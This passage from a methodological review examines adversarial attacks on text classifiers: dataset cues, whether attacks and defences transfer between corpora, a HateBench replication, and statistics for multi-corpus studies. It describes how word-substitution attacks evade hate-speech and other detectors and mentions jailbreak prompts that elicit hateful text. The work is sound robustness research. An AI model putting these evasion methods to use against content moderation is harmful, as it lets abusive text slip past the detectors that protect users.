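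A low score on part of the input can mislead as well. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduces a corpus of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model. In its second round, RoBERTa scored only 42.6% when given the hypothesis alone, but it scored only 43.3% on the full pairs. Testing on part of the input also misses any cue in the part left out. In FEVEROUS, evidence from the very top of a Wikipedia page is slightly more common for supported claims, and a classifier given only the claim can't detect this.

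Deleting texts that contain a cue can create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear mostly in neutral and entailed sentences. They recommend balancing the cue across the labels instead.

Schuster and colleagues weakened such cues in FEVER by giving some training claims more weight than others. Before reweighting, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims. Reweighting lowered that share to 35%, close to the third expected with three labels and no cue. They also wrote a test set in which every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. A classifier that reads only the claim can score no more than 50% on this set. BERT's accuracy was 86.2% on the ordinary test pairs and 58.3% on the new ones. Training with the new weights raised its accuracy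 on the new pairs only to 61.6% and lowered its accuracy on the ordinary pairs to 84.6%.

The small gain suggests that the phrases with the highest LMI were not the only problem. Some of the new pairs contradict real facts, such as by describing the English actor Tim Roth as American. BERT may have used information about him learned in earlier training, which would be a different failure from relying on "did not".

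Schuster and colleagues did not attack their retrained classifiers. To study attacks, researchers would need to train the same classifier once on the original data and once on the balanced data, then run the same attack on both versions with the same limits. Masking the cue only in the test texts is a weaker check, because the classifier will still react if the attack introduces a cue for another label. Researchers should also mask the same number of other words in a comparison group, since any masking leaves the attack with fewer words to replace. If the success rate falls from 80% to 40% with the cue masked but only to 75% in the comparison group, the cue explains most of the drop.

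Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy pairs, which fastText labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard pairs, which it mislabelled. Three leading models of the time scored 92–93% on the easy pairs and 69–73% on the hard ones. Comparing an attack's success on the two groups requires no new texts. But some hard pairs may be difficult for reasons other than a lack of cues, such as a questionable label, so a contrast set gives clearer evidence about a particular cue.

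The strongest check is to repeat the attack on a corpus built for the same task but collected differently. *Fool Me Twice* (2021) describes a fact-checking corpus collected through a game and reports no word pairs that gave away refuted claims, whereas FEVER has many, such as "did not" and "is only". An attack that works on FEVER but fails on this corpus may depend on FEVER's cues, though it probably doesn't if it works equally well on both.

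A new corpus can share accidental cues with the old one. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), language models wrote new hypotheses for SNLI-style pairs. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI, but 88% on the hypotheses written by GPT-4. The machine-written sentences apparently contain many of the same cues, in a stronger form. Researchers who replicate an SNLI attack on such data may therefore reproduce the artefact and mistake it for confirmation of the original finding.

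### Why a cue can still be a real weakness

These results are arguably more than flaws in the data, because an attacker can exploit a deployed classifier's failures whatever their cause. If a service uses a contract checker trained on the clauses in Xu and colleagues' study, a company could hide an unfair clause by working in a few words such as "payment" and "please". Xu and colleagues note that this requires only the training data, not access to the classifier, so a leak of that data would be a security problem. The SNLI triggers also worked on the classifier that wasn't used in the search, cutting its accuracy on entailment pairs by about 90 points. Cues may help attacks transfer between classifiers, because different classifiers learn them from the same data.

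Some cues reflect true relations that a classifier should learn, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing the easy SNLI pairs could stop a model from learning these relations. The individual examples are correct, and the problem is how often each kind appears.

The objection holds for the classifier, but not for the attack or the type of text. Adding "tv" defeats a classifier trained on SNLI, which is a concern for anyone who relies on that classifier. The result gives no reason to expect that "tv" will fool a classifier trained on other sentence pairs, or that the search algorithm that found such triggers will outperform others on news. The cause of the failure also affects the choice of defence. More balanced training data can weaken a known cue, but it will do little about the courtroom words that fooled LEGAL-BERT if their effect comes from unfamiliar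 language.

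## Whether attacks and defences carry over from one corpus to another

The triggers found on SNLI also fooled a version of the classifier that the search had not used. Researchers call this transfer, but they use the same word for two other claims, that an attack works on a new corpus and that a defence still helps there.

| Claim | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| An altered text fools other classifiers | The altered text and its corpus | The classifier |
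| An attack works on another corpus | The attack's procedure, or something it learned on the first corpus | The texts, and usually the classifier |
| A defence works on another corpus | The classifier trained to resist attacks | The texts under attack |

### The same altered text against other classifiers

*Generating Universal Language Adversarial Examples by Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compared 63 classifiers on AG News and MR. The researchers attacked each classifier on 1,000 test texts, drew 500 of the successful adversarial examples at random, and gave these to the other classifiers trained on the same corpus. On average, the examples fooled another classifier about 35% of the time.

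The transfer rate between two classifiers depends on the direction. Texts altered to fool an LSTM fooled BERT and its relatives 19% of the time, while texts altered to fool the BERT group fooled LSTMs 36% of the time. The rate also depends on how much the two classifiers have in common. The units in which they read a text (characters, pieces of words or whole words) made the biggest difference, followed by the type of network, the word vectors and the number of layers. This order was the same for both attacks tested and on both corpora, news and film reviews, though that is only a small replication.

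However, no altered text from one corpus was tested on classifiers trained on the other, and all the classifiers for a corpus were trained on the same texts. Changing "cut" to "contract" in an AG News item about NASA's budget fooled all 63 classifiers. This is strong evidence that classifiers trained on AG News share a weakness, but it gives no reason to expect the same change to fool a film-review classifier, which has learned different labels from different texts.

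In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) examined models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and build on each other's work. They found that 71.3% of the altered texts that fooled an original model also fooled a model made by training the original further. This is about twice the rate that Yuan and colleagues found, perhaps because the later model starts from the original's parameters, although the two studies used different attacks and models.

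### Learning on one corpus which words matter on another

Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, avoid TextFooler's word-ranking queries by learning the ranking from a different corpus.

1. *Train on a similar corpus.* A selector network picks a fixed number of words from each text, and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. Training looks for the selector that maximises I(X_S; Y), the information that the selected words X_S carry about the label Y.
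2. *Rank the words.* The attacker discards the second network and runs the selector on the text under attack. The selector's scores give the order in which to replace words, without any query to the target classifier.
3. *Replace them.* From here the attack works like TextFooler.

The experiments used IMDb, MR, Yelp and a set of film reviews from Amazon. For attacks on BERT, for example, the ranking for IMDb came from Yelp and the one for MR came from Amazon. Each cell of the table gives TextFooler's figure first, then the method's.

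| Classifier | Corpus attacked | After-attack accuracy | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | IMDb | 11.9%, 11.3% | 981, 874 | 18.7, 22.0 |
| BERT | MR | 13.6%, 13.3% | 182, 184 | 4.2, 4.8 |
| Convolutional network | IMDb | 0.6%, 0.6% | 444, 405 | 5.8, 9.1 |
| Convolutional network | Amazon | 3.9%, 4.0% | 379, 349 | 5.0, 6.5 |
| Convolutional network | MR | 1.5%, 1.3% | 113, 109 | 2.3, 2.8 |
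| LSTM | IMDb | 0.0%, 0.1% | 500, 441 | 7.6, 11.3 |
| LSTM | Amazon | 2.2%, 2.4% | 393, 369 | 7.0, 8.7 |
| LSTM | MR | 2.1%, 2.3% | 118, 114 | 2.5, 2.9 |

The attack was about as successful as TextFooler, with after-attack accuracy always within 0.6 points of TextFooler's. It used 9–12% fewer queries on IMDb, 6–8% fewer on Amazon and at most 4% fewer on MR, where it needed slightly more than TextFooler against BERT.

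Ranking the words in an average IMDb review takes TextFooler about 216 queries, so an equally good ranking that needed no queries would save about that many. The actual saving was only 40 to 107. The attack used the rest on extra substitutions, presumably because the borrowed ranking put some unimportant words too early. It changed 14% to 57% more words than TextFooler across the eight tests.

After-attack accuracy does not show this drawback, because an attack with no limit on edits will often succeed eventually even if it ranks words poorly. Hossam and colleagues also count it as an advantage that their method needs fewer queries per changed word (39.7 instead of 52.5 against BERT on IMDb). But that ratio falls whenever an attack changes more words with the same number of queries, so a worse ranking can make the attack look more efficient. A comparison with replacing words in random order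 would be more useful, because that also needs no ranking queries.

Hossam and colleagues report only the best-performing source corpus for each test, whereas a real attacker would have to choose one beforehand. All four corpora also consist of reviews labelled positive or negative, and the researchers argue that the method works because restaurant and film reviews use similar language. A selector trained on reviews would select words that express a verdict, which are little help with topic labels. The results therefore support transfer only between review corpora.

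Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) report in *FlipJev* that, for newer decision models, an added text found on one dataset changed an average of 18% of answers on another. It changed at least half of the answers in 11 of 72 ordered pairs of datasets. However, the question put to the model changed along with the data.

### One defence, trained afresh on each corpus

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* introduces A2T, an attack designed to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. It uses the classifier's gradients to rank all the words at once, and a smaller language model to check sentence similarity. Attacking 1,000 IMDb reviews took about 100 minutes with A2T and 288 with TextFooler. To use A2T as a defence, the researchers train a classifier normally for one pass through the data, then make three more passes, each time adding new adversarial examples equal to about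 20% of the training set.

They did this separately for IMDb, MR, Yelp and SNLI, and attacked each classifier on 1,000 texts from its own corpus. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against BERT, first with ordinary training and then with A2T training. PSO is particle swarm optimisation.

| Attack | IMDb | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9, 12.7 | 20.9, 13.2 | 25.4, 11.5 | 53.3, 15.6 |
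| TextFooler | 85.0, 66.0 | 91.6, 90.6 | 55.9, 57.9 | 97.5, 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5, 46.7 | 52.6, 51.5 | 37.8, 34.4 | 76.7, 75.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5, 70.9 | 82.1, 80.4 | 67.9, 65.4 | 98.5, 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8, 16.5 | 81.6, 73.2 | 40.3, 26.4 | 92.1, 89.1 |

The defence helps against A2T itself on every corpus, but its effect on other attacks depends heavily on the corpus. On IMDb it lowers the success rates of all four other attacks by 14 to 27 points, so someone who studied only IMDb would conclude that it also protects against attacks not used in training. On MR, the success rates of three of the four fall by less than two points, which could easily be chance.

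Text length does not explain the difference, because Yelp reviews are long too and TextFooler's success rate on them rose slightly after the defence. The amount of training data does not explain it either, since IMDb had 20,000 training texts, more than MR (8,500) but fewer than Yelp (30,000) and SNLI (550,000). The Yelp result also depends on the model: with RoBERTa, A2T training lowered TextFooler's success rate from 74.5% to 68.7%.

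Some of the gain on IMDb may come simply from having more training texts. Adding texts translated into German and back, which involves no attack, lowered A2T's success against BERT from 42.9% to 33.1% on IMDb, but only from 20.9% to 19.2% on MR.

A defence can stop altered texts from transferring to the defended classifier without making that classifier more robust. The defended classifier correctly labelled 87% of 1,000 altered Yelp texts with which TextFooler had fooled the ordinary BERT classifier. But when TextFooler attacked the defended classifier directly, it succeeded on 57.9% of texts, compared with 55.9% without the defence. Testing only on the old adversarial examples would have made the defence look effective.

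The researchers ran A2T training separately for each corpus, so these results don't test whether the defence carries over from one to another. They did test their classifiers on a second corpus, but only on unaltered texts. On Yelp reviews, A2T training raised BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 92.5% when the model was trained on IMDb, but lowered it from 90.6% to 88.5% when it was trained on MR. Better accuracy on ordinary Yelp reviews does not imply better resistance to attacks on them. Testing that resistance would require running the attacks on Yelp reviews against both the classifier defended on IMDb and an ordinary IMDb classifier.

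### Defences that compare a text with its reconstruction

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, suppose that the vectors a language model produces for ordinary texts occupy a limited region, or manifold, made up of several separate parts. Adversarial examples tend to fall outside this region. The defence, TMD, moves every incoming vector back to the region before it reaches the classifier.

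A generator G first learns to produce vectors like those of the training texts. For an incoming vector t, another network estimates which part c of the region it belongs to. The defence then draws several random inputs z and keeps the one that produces the closest match:

t̂ = G(z\*, c), where z\* is the sampled z with the smallest ‖G(z, c) − t‖.

The classifier labels t̂ instead of t. On IMDb, adversarial examples lay further from the region than ordinary reviews. Reviews with the same proportion of words replaced by random synonyms did not, so substitution alone doesn't explain the distance.

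Nguyen and Luu compared TMD with three other defences. ASCC and DNE train the classifier on mixtures of each word's synonyms, while SAFER takes a vote over copies of the text with randomly chosen synonyms. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy after attack on 1,000 texts per corpus.

| Defence | AG News: PWWS | AG News: TextFooler | IMDb: PWWS | IMDb: TextFooler | Yelp: PWWS | Yelp: TextFooler |
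|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 27.9 | 6.5 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 10.5 |
| ASCC | 32.8 | 31.4 | 15.1 | 12.4 | 19.4 | 15.7 |
| DNE | 34.0 | 33.6 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 33.3 | 31.2 |
| SAFER | 39.3 | 35.5 | 41.4 | 39.1 | 29.8 | 25.8 |
| TMD | 70.0 | 50.0 | 38.7 | 44.2 | 36.8 | 40.9 |

Under the PWWS attack, the defences ASCC and DNE help BERT on both review corpora, Yelp and IMDb, but leave it less accurate on AG News than it would be with no defence. Under the same attack, TMD leads by about 31 points on AG News but is slightly behind SAFER on IMDb. Across the study's three language models and three attacks, TMD came first in all nine comparisons on AG News, eight of nine on Yelp and six of nine on IMDb.

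TMD improves accuracy over having no defence more on film reviews than on news, although its lead over other defences is more consistent on news. Under TextFooler, it raised BERT's accuracy by 42 points on IMDb and 22 on AG News. The gain was larger on IMDb because the undefended classifier had so little accuracy left there.

Nguyen and Luu suggest that the undefended models did worse on reviews because longer texts give an attacker more room to change words. But their attacks could change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDb and Yelp. For texts of average length, that means about 16 words on AG News, 18 on Yelp and 31 on IMDb. Although AG News and Yelp allowed almost the same number of changes, undefended BERT kept 28% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News and 11% on Yelp. The number of labels, the number of queries allowed or the wording of the texts may also matter.

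TMD would also have to learn a new region for a new corpus. If it kept the one learned from film reviews, ordinary news items might fall outside it, and TMD would then alter texts that nobody had attacked. The published tests always use a region learned from the corpus being tested, so they don't measure this risk.

Some detectors of machine-written text also rely on reconstruction. A language model rewrites the text, and the detector measures the distance between the two versions, which is usually smaller if a machine wrote the original. In *Learn-to-Distance*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) learn the distance measure from examples of human and machine writing, because a fixed measure that suits one language model or dataset may do badly on another. Across 24 datasets and more than 100 settings, their detector beat its rivals in most cases, though a rival may still do better on a particular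 corpus. They report that their detector also held up better under adversarial attack.

A detector's results can change even when the kind of text stays the same. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on news, an earlier detector, Fast-DetectGPT, could tell human articles from machine-rewritten ones only when the rewriting prompt was known. A detector that fails on a new news corpus may therefore be failing because of a new prompt rather than a new style of news.

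### Training on one corpus before another

Developers often train a model on a large corpus and then on a small one for the task they care about. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested how training on the first corpus affects attacks on the second. They used three corpora of texts labelled biased or non-biased, covering hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They trained a model on 12,000 texts from one corpus and then on 600 from another. For comparison, they trained the same type of model on only the 600.

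In one pair of results, the corpus a model is trained on first seems to determine whether attacks on a second corpus succeed more or less often. A2T succeeded on 25.4% of the gender-bias texts that GPT-2 large had classified correctly. Earlier training on political bias lowered this rate to 19.0%, a relative fall of 25%, while earlier training on hate speech raised it to 33.0%, a relative rise of 30%. The table shows these relative changes for all ten models.

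| Model | A2T: political bias first | A2T: hate speech first | TextFooler: political bias first | TextFooler: hate speech first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +82% | +44% | +12% | +6% |
| GPT-2 medium | +29% | +12% | +5% | +3% |
| GPT-2 large | −25% | +30% | −1% | −4% |
| GPT-2 XL | +22% | +13% | +14% | −5% |
| BERT | +54% | +39% | +25% | +16% |
| BERT-large | +1% | −18% | +15% | +12% |
| RoBERTa | +51% | +41% | +15% | +6% |
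| RoBERTa-large | +20% | −13% | −17% | −7% |
| Phi-2 | +38% | −5% | −5% | −7% |
| Gemma 2B | +43% | +10% | +3% | −9% |

Political bias lowered A2T's success only for GPT-2 large. It raised A2T's success for the other nine models, although barely for BERT-large. Under TextFooler, the contrast disappears even for GPT-2 large. A developer who read only GPT-2 large's A2T results would choose political bias as the safer first corpus, which would be the worse choice for most of the other models.

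Across all pairs of corpora, both attacks and all ten models, earlier training on another corpus made attacks more successful in 88 of 120 cases, including all six A2T tests on BERT. Qin and colleagues found the same tendency among BERT models on Hugging Face, where further training raised attack success by 12.6% on average, but they found the opposite among Electra models.

Turbal and colleagues conclude that larger models suffer less from this effect. Many of their comparisons support this, but on political bias the average rise was larger for RoBERTa-large (33.5%) than for the smaller RoBERTa (27.9%). They also report a single value for each sequence of corpora, without indicating how much it would vary if they retrained the model. The second stage used only 600 texts, so some of the smaller changes may come from chance differences in training.

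In a further experiment, they trained models on hate speech, political bias and gender bias in turn, with adversarial examples making up 10% of the training data, then tested them on all three corpora again. This nearly tests whether a defence lasts when a model moves to another corpus. But they used adversarial examples at every stage, so the experiment can't show whether protection carried over from an earlier corpus or was learned on a later one.

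The results of that experiment also look unreliable. In the TextFooler tests with adversarial training, BERT-large's accuracy on unaltered texts is exactly 2.05 points above BERT's in all six evaluations, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models. For BERT without adversarial training, accuracy on hate speech falls from 78.34% to 30.43% under TextFooler. That implies an attack success rate of 61%, but the reported rate is 87.13%.

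## What a replication on several corpora requires

An attack's success rate can change on a new corpus because the texts are of a different kind, but also because of which texts the researchers sampled, random variation between training runs, or an unnoticed difference in settings. Researchers have to design a replication so that they can tell these causes apart.

### The same experiment on three sets of texts

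HateBench, a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues, tested how well automatic detectors recognise hate speech written by language models. In one experiment, the researchers altered 120 texts that three detectors had all flagged as hateful until a detector no longer flagged them. They used DeepWordBug, TextBugger, PWWS, TextFooler, a language model that paraphrases, and a version of TextFooler that doesn't change the names of the targeted groups.

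In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in three stages. They attacked the same 120 texts again, then 120 new texts from the same corpus, then 120 texts from a corpus they generated themselves. The table shows averages of twelve success rates, from six attacks on each of two detectors, Google's Perspective and an open model called TweetHate. The averages and the last correlation are calculated from the rates for each attack.

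| Texts attacked | Average success rate | Rank correlation of the twelve rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original 120, as first published | 86.6% | – |
| Original 120, attacked again | 87.0% | 0.96 with the published rates |
| 120 fresh texts, same corpus | 80.8% | 0.92 with the repeat |
| 120 texts, new corpus | 83.6% | 0.80 with the repeat |

Rerunning the programs on the same texts barely changed the results, so it added little error. Becker and colleagues give the largest deviation as a fall of 3.5 points, for restricted TextFooler on TweetHate, but their table includes a rise of 5.0 points for paraphrasing on the same detector.

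OpenAI had deprecated the third detector, text-moderation, so Becker and colleagues replaced it with its successor, omni-moderation. Success rates on the original 120 texts then differed from the published ones by about 5 points on average for this detector, compared with about 1 point for the other two. A study that changed the corpus and the detector together could not separate their effects.

The average was 6.2 points lower on the fresh texts, but the attacks ranked mostly the same. TextFooler was still the most successful against both detectors, and DeepWordBug was still the least successful.

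The new corpus resembles the original in how its hateful texts were produced. Becker and colleagues added three language models to the original six, but two of the three, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, wrote no hateful texts. Mistral-Instruct wrote about a quarter of the hateful texts, and models from the original study wrote the rest in response to the same kinds of prompt. Even so, PWWS fell from second place to fourth against Perspective. The labels also came from a language model instead of people, and they differed from human labels on 12.4% of a sample of 900 texts.

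### Six texts that had already passed

A detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. In the original study, a text counted as hateful during selection if text-moderation scored it above 0.055, but during the attack it counted as harmless if its score was below 0.37. A text scoring 0.20 could therefore enter the experiment as hateful and count as harmless before anyone changed a word. Becker and colleagues found six such texts among the 120.

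The error in the success rate depends on whether the program counts these six texts as successes. DeepWordBug's published success rate against text-moderation is 72.8%, which matches 83 out of 114, so the program seems to have left them out. Counting them would have given 89 out of 120, or 74.2%. The error would be larger for a weak attack. If an attack fooled the detector on 10% of the 114 valid texts, counting the other six would raise its success rate to 14.5%.

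The six borderline texts are probably not enough to explain the 6.2-point drop on the fresh sample, although Becker and colleagues argue that they are. They attribute the drop to the OpenAI detector and TweetHate, but in their figures only Perspective and TweetHate give a drop of 6.2 points, and those two detectors used the same thresholds for selection and attack. The six texts could still have been easy to push past Perspective and TweetHate. But even if every attack on them succeeded, the success rate would be 86.3% for the other 114 texts, compared with 87.0% for all 120, so replacing the six with ordinary texts would lower the average by less than one point.

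Another fault in the original sample could matter more. Texts from jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a language model's safety rules, made up 95% of the eligible texts but only 83% of the 120 selected. That gap is six times the standard error for a random draw. If texts from ordinary prompts are milder, having too many of them would make the sample easier to attack.

Requiring all three detectors to agree also selects for the most obviously hateful texts, and replacing one detector changes which texts qualify. Two studies can therefore attack different kinds of text from the same corpus. Researchers should publish the rule, the thresholds and the number of texts excluded at each step. Shen and colleagues did not report their thresholds in the paper, so Becker and colleagues had to contact them and reconstruct the values from the data.

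### How much 120 texts can show

If an attack succeeds on a share p of n independently drawn texts, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

A success rate of 87% on 120 texts has a standard error of 3.1 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. The margin on the difference between two separate samples of 120 is wider, about 9 points, because both samples have sampling error. A drop of 6 points for any single attack is within that margin. Detecting a true drop of that size with 80% probability would take about 550 texts in each sample.

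Becker and colleagues report much stronger evidence, p = 0.0012, from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the twelve differences by size and calculates how often chance alone would make them favour one side so heavily. The value matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which they used for the repeat on the original texts, would give 0.0024.

The larger problem is that the test treats the twelve differences as separate pieces of evidence, although every attack used the same two sets of texts. If the fresh sample happened to contain more texts that are hard to attack by any method, most of the twelve rates would fall together. The test shows that the attacks did worse on one set of 120 texts than on another, but it can't show that another fresh sample would also give lower rates. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference may come from the small samples.

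### What to hold fixed and what to vary

Researchers should run the same version of the attack on every corpus, with the same filters, edit limit and query limit. A fixed limit per text restricts attacks on long texts more, so they should report results under several limits. When people check whether the altered texts are valid, the question, number of raters and scoring rule should also stay the same, and the sample should be large enough to estimate the share of valid texts. Becker and colleagues examined ten altered texts for each attack and detector. If eight of ten are valid, the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

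**Text length.** The simplest method is to draw texts from the same range of lengths in every corpus, for example 120 to 220 words. The results then apply only to texts of that length, which may be unusual for a corpus. Alternatively, researchers can keep all the texts and estimate the effect of length with a model such as

log[p / (1 − p)] = a_c + b · log(words),

where p is the probability that an attack succeeds, a_c is a separate constant for each corpus c, and b is the effect of length. This works only if the lengths overlap. If every news item has 30 to 50 words and every abstract 150 to 250, the model has to guess how an attack would do on a 200-word news item.

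**Register and task.** Comparing IMDb with AG News changes the style of the texts and the meaning of the labels together. To separate them, researchers need both tasks in both registers. In this table of invented success rates, the labels account for 25 points and the register for 5:

| | Sentiment labels | Topic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 85% | 60% |
| News | 80% | 55% |

Researchers who had only the top left and bottom right cells would find a 30-point gap and might conclude that news is much harder to attack.

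In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) report attacks that insert sentences to steer a decision model towards a particular answer. For one version of the model, the attacks succeeded on 30.4% of items from four familiar test sets, 12.7% of items with twelve answer options that the model had not been trained on, and 52.0% of items in other languages. Khan and P could not explain the gap because the sets differ in labels, number of options and language, and they say they did not test which difference was responsible.

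Their success rates also cover only items that the model answered correctly before the attack, which were 93.6% of the familiar items, 82.0% of those with the new options and 72.5% of those in other languages. Attacking only correct answers is sensible, but when the share excluded differs this much between groups, there is reason to report after-attack accuracy on all the texts as well.

**Training runs.** A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a classifier, such as its initial weights and the order of the texts. Suppose five seeds give success rates of 78%, 84%, 81%, 88% and 79% for the same attack on the same corpus, a standard deviation of about 4 points. With one training run on each of two corpora, seeds alone could then produce a gap of about 11 points, and five runs on each would reduce that gap to about 6.

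**Accuracy before the attack.** A classifier that does not work can look perfectly robust. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report that BERT-Attack had a 0% success rate against RoBERTa, which they describe as complete resilience. But RoBERTa's accuracy before the attack was only 35%, so the program skipped the 13 of 20 texts that RoBERTa misclassified and attacked the other 7. With no successes in seven attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 41%. A summary table in the same report puts the accuracy at 20%, which would leave only four texts to attack.

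The corpus behind these results is unclear. Gidatkar and colleagues say that they tested RoBERTa on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering corpus, but the inputs averaged 8.7 words, the same as in their test of BERT, which they say used SST-2. In Asthana and colleagues' study, RoBERTa labelled 92.7% of SST-2 texts correctly. If Gidatkar and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on SST-2, its 35% accuracy would suggest that nobody had trained this copy for the task.

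A broken classifier can easily produce a success rate of 0%. If it gives every text the same label, no edit changes its answer, and its accuracy equals the share of texts with that label both before and after the attack. A classifier whose scores are close to the threshold would change its answer after almost any edit. That could be why TextFooler succeeded on 45 of 48 texts against a BERT model with 48% accuracy in the same report. Before attacking a classifier, researchers should check that it predicts every label at least some of the time, and compare its accuracy with published figures and with always choosing the most common label. They should also run the checks for accidental cues at this point.

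### Word pairs, texts and corpora as samples

Many measurements in this literature come in groups. In the human edits to IMDb reviews, for example, each changed word gives a pair of an old and a new word, and pairs from one review share its topic, its author's style and the person who edited it. If a group contains m measurements and r is the correlation between two measurements from the same group, the variance of their overall average is larger than for independent measurements by a factor called the design effect:

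1 + (m − 1)r.

Mozes and colleagues analysed 1,303 human word pairs. Judging by the success rates and sentiment ratings, these came from at most about 126 reviews, or roughly 10.3 pairs per review. If pairs from the same review have a correlation of r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9.3 × 0.1 = 1.93, so the 1,303 pairs carry about as much information as 674 independent ones.

The table applies this to one of their findings, that 22.9% of the words people replaced carried sentiment, compared with 16.5% of those BAE replaced. It uses the same design effect for both attackers. A gap normally counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors.

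| Correlation within a review (r) | Design effect | Equivalent independent pairs | Size of the gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,303 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 674 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 343 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 230 | 1.8 |

The gap probably holds, since a correlation as high as 0.5 seems unlikely for this measure, but it is much less certain than the original test implies. The drop in word frequency is better supported. Even if r were 1, so that each review counted as a single observation, the average drop of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 1.14.

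Reviews edited by the same person may also resemble one another. Grouping by worker puts about 30 pairs in each of 43 groups, and a correlation of 0.1 within groups gives a design effect of 3.9. The edits are public, so anyone could calculate the actual correlations. People and algorithms attacked the same reviews, so comparing the two kinds of attack review by review would remove some of the variation.

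The same formula applies to the twelve HateBench rates. If the attacks tend to succeed or fail on the same texts, averaging the twelve rates removes less error than it would if the attacks were independent. Given the sampling errors above, the 6.2-point drop is no longer significant once the average correlation between two attacks' outcomes on a text reaches about 0.4. A correlation that high is plausible for attacks with such similar methods, so the fresh sample is weak evidence that the original success rates were too high.

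Khan and P handle this problem by treating the item as the unit, so five attack wordings tried on one item count as a single observation. They average the success of the wordings on each item, then estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of items from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result.

The general principle is older than text classifiers. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised experiments that tested a sample of people on a small set of words and drew conclusions about language. The statistics allowed for differences between people but not between words. Clark argued that researchers who want to generalise to language have to treat the words, like the people, as a random sample.

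In attack research, texts take the place of Clark's words, and corpora form a further level. A claim about IMDb needs a random sample of IMDb reviews. A claim about English text in general needs a sample of corpora as well, and adding more texts from the same corpora is a poor substitute. For N corpora with n texts each, the variance of the average success rate is

σ_C² / N + σ_T² / (N · n),

where σ_C is the standard deviation between corpora and σ_T the standard deviation between texts within a corpus.

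In Asthana and colleagues' benchmark, TextFooler's success rates vary between corpora with a standard deviation of 17 points. If each text counts as 0 or 100, a success rate of 83% implies a standard deviation of about 37 points between texts. With these figures, the mean success rate over six corpora of 120 texts each has a standard error of roughly 7.1 points. Using a hundred times as many texts per corpus would lower it only to 7.0, while spreading the original 720 texts over twelve corpora would lower it to 5.1.

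However, researchers choose corpora that are public, labelled and familiar rather than drawing them at random, so even these calculations are optimistic for kinds of text that no such corpus represents.

### Testing for an effect in several corpora

Researchers often test the same claim on each corpus separately and count the significant results. The count can be too high, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017), Dror and colleagues instead recommend a partial conjunction test, which tests whether an effect is present in at least u of the N corpora.

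To carry it out, sort the p-values from smallest to largest and call them p₍₁₎ to p₍N₎. The simplest version, which does not require the corpora to be independent, calculates

p(u of N) = (N − u + 1) · p₍u₎.

Suppose that five corpora give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.200 for the claim that one attack beats another.

| Claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An effect in at least 1 corpus | 5 × 0.001 | 0.005 |
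| At least 2 | 4 × 0.004 | 0.016 |
| At least 3 | 3 × 0.012 | 0.036 |
| At least 4 | 2 × 0.030 | 0.060 |
| All 5 | 1 × 0.200 | 0.200 |

If a calculated value is smaller than the one above it, the larger value replaces it. The researchers then read down the table and stop at the first result above 0.05. They can claim an effect in at least three corpora, although four of the five p-values are below 0.05 on their own. In this version, they can also name the three corpora with the smallest p-values as showing the effect, because Holm's procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, uses the same products.

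Fisher's method is more powerful if the corpora are independent. Corpora that share texts, raters or a single trained classifier are not. To test whether the finding holds in at least four corpora, the method combines the two largest p-values, 0.030 and 0.200, by adding their logarithms. This gives a p-value of 0.037, which supports the claim. Researchers have to choose the method before they see the results.

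The p-values must be one-sided and test for an effect in the same direction on every corpus. With two-sided tests, a corpus where the weaker attack did much better would count as support. The p-values must also account for grouping among word pairs or texts, because the method doesn't correct p-values that are too small. The result doesn't show that the effect is absent from the other two corpora, or that it would appear outside these five.

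### Predicting the result on a new corpus

A prediction interval estimates where the next result will fall. For N corpora with average success rate x̄ and standard deviation s, it is

x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/N),

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the new corpus's own departure from the average, and 1/N for the uncertainty of the average itself.

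Under the 500-query cap, TextFooler succeeded on 92% of texts in Climate Change, 51% in IMDb, 94% in SST-2, 82% in Wikipedia Talk, 83% in Hatebase and 98% in Civil Comments. The average is 83.3% and the standard deviation 17.0 points. For six corpora t is 2.57, so the 95% interval is

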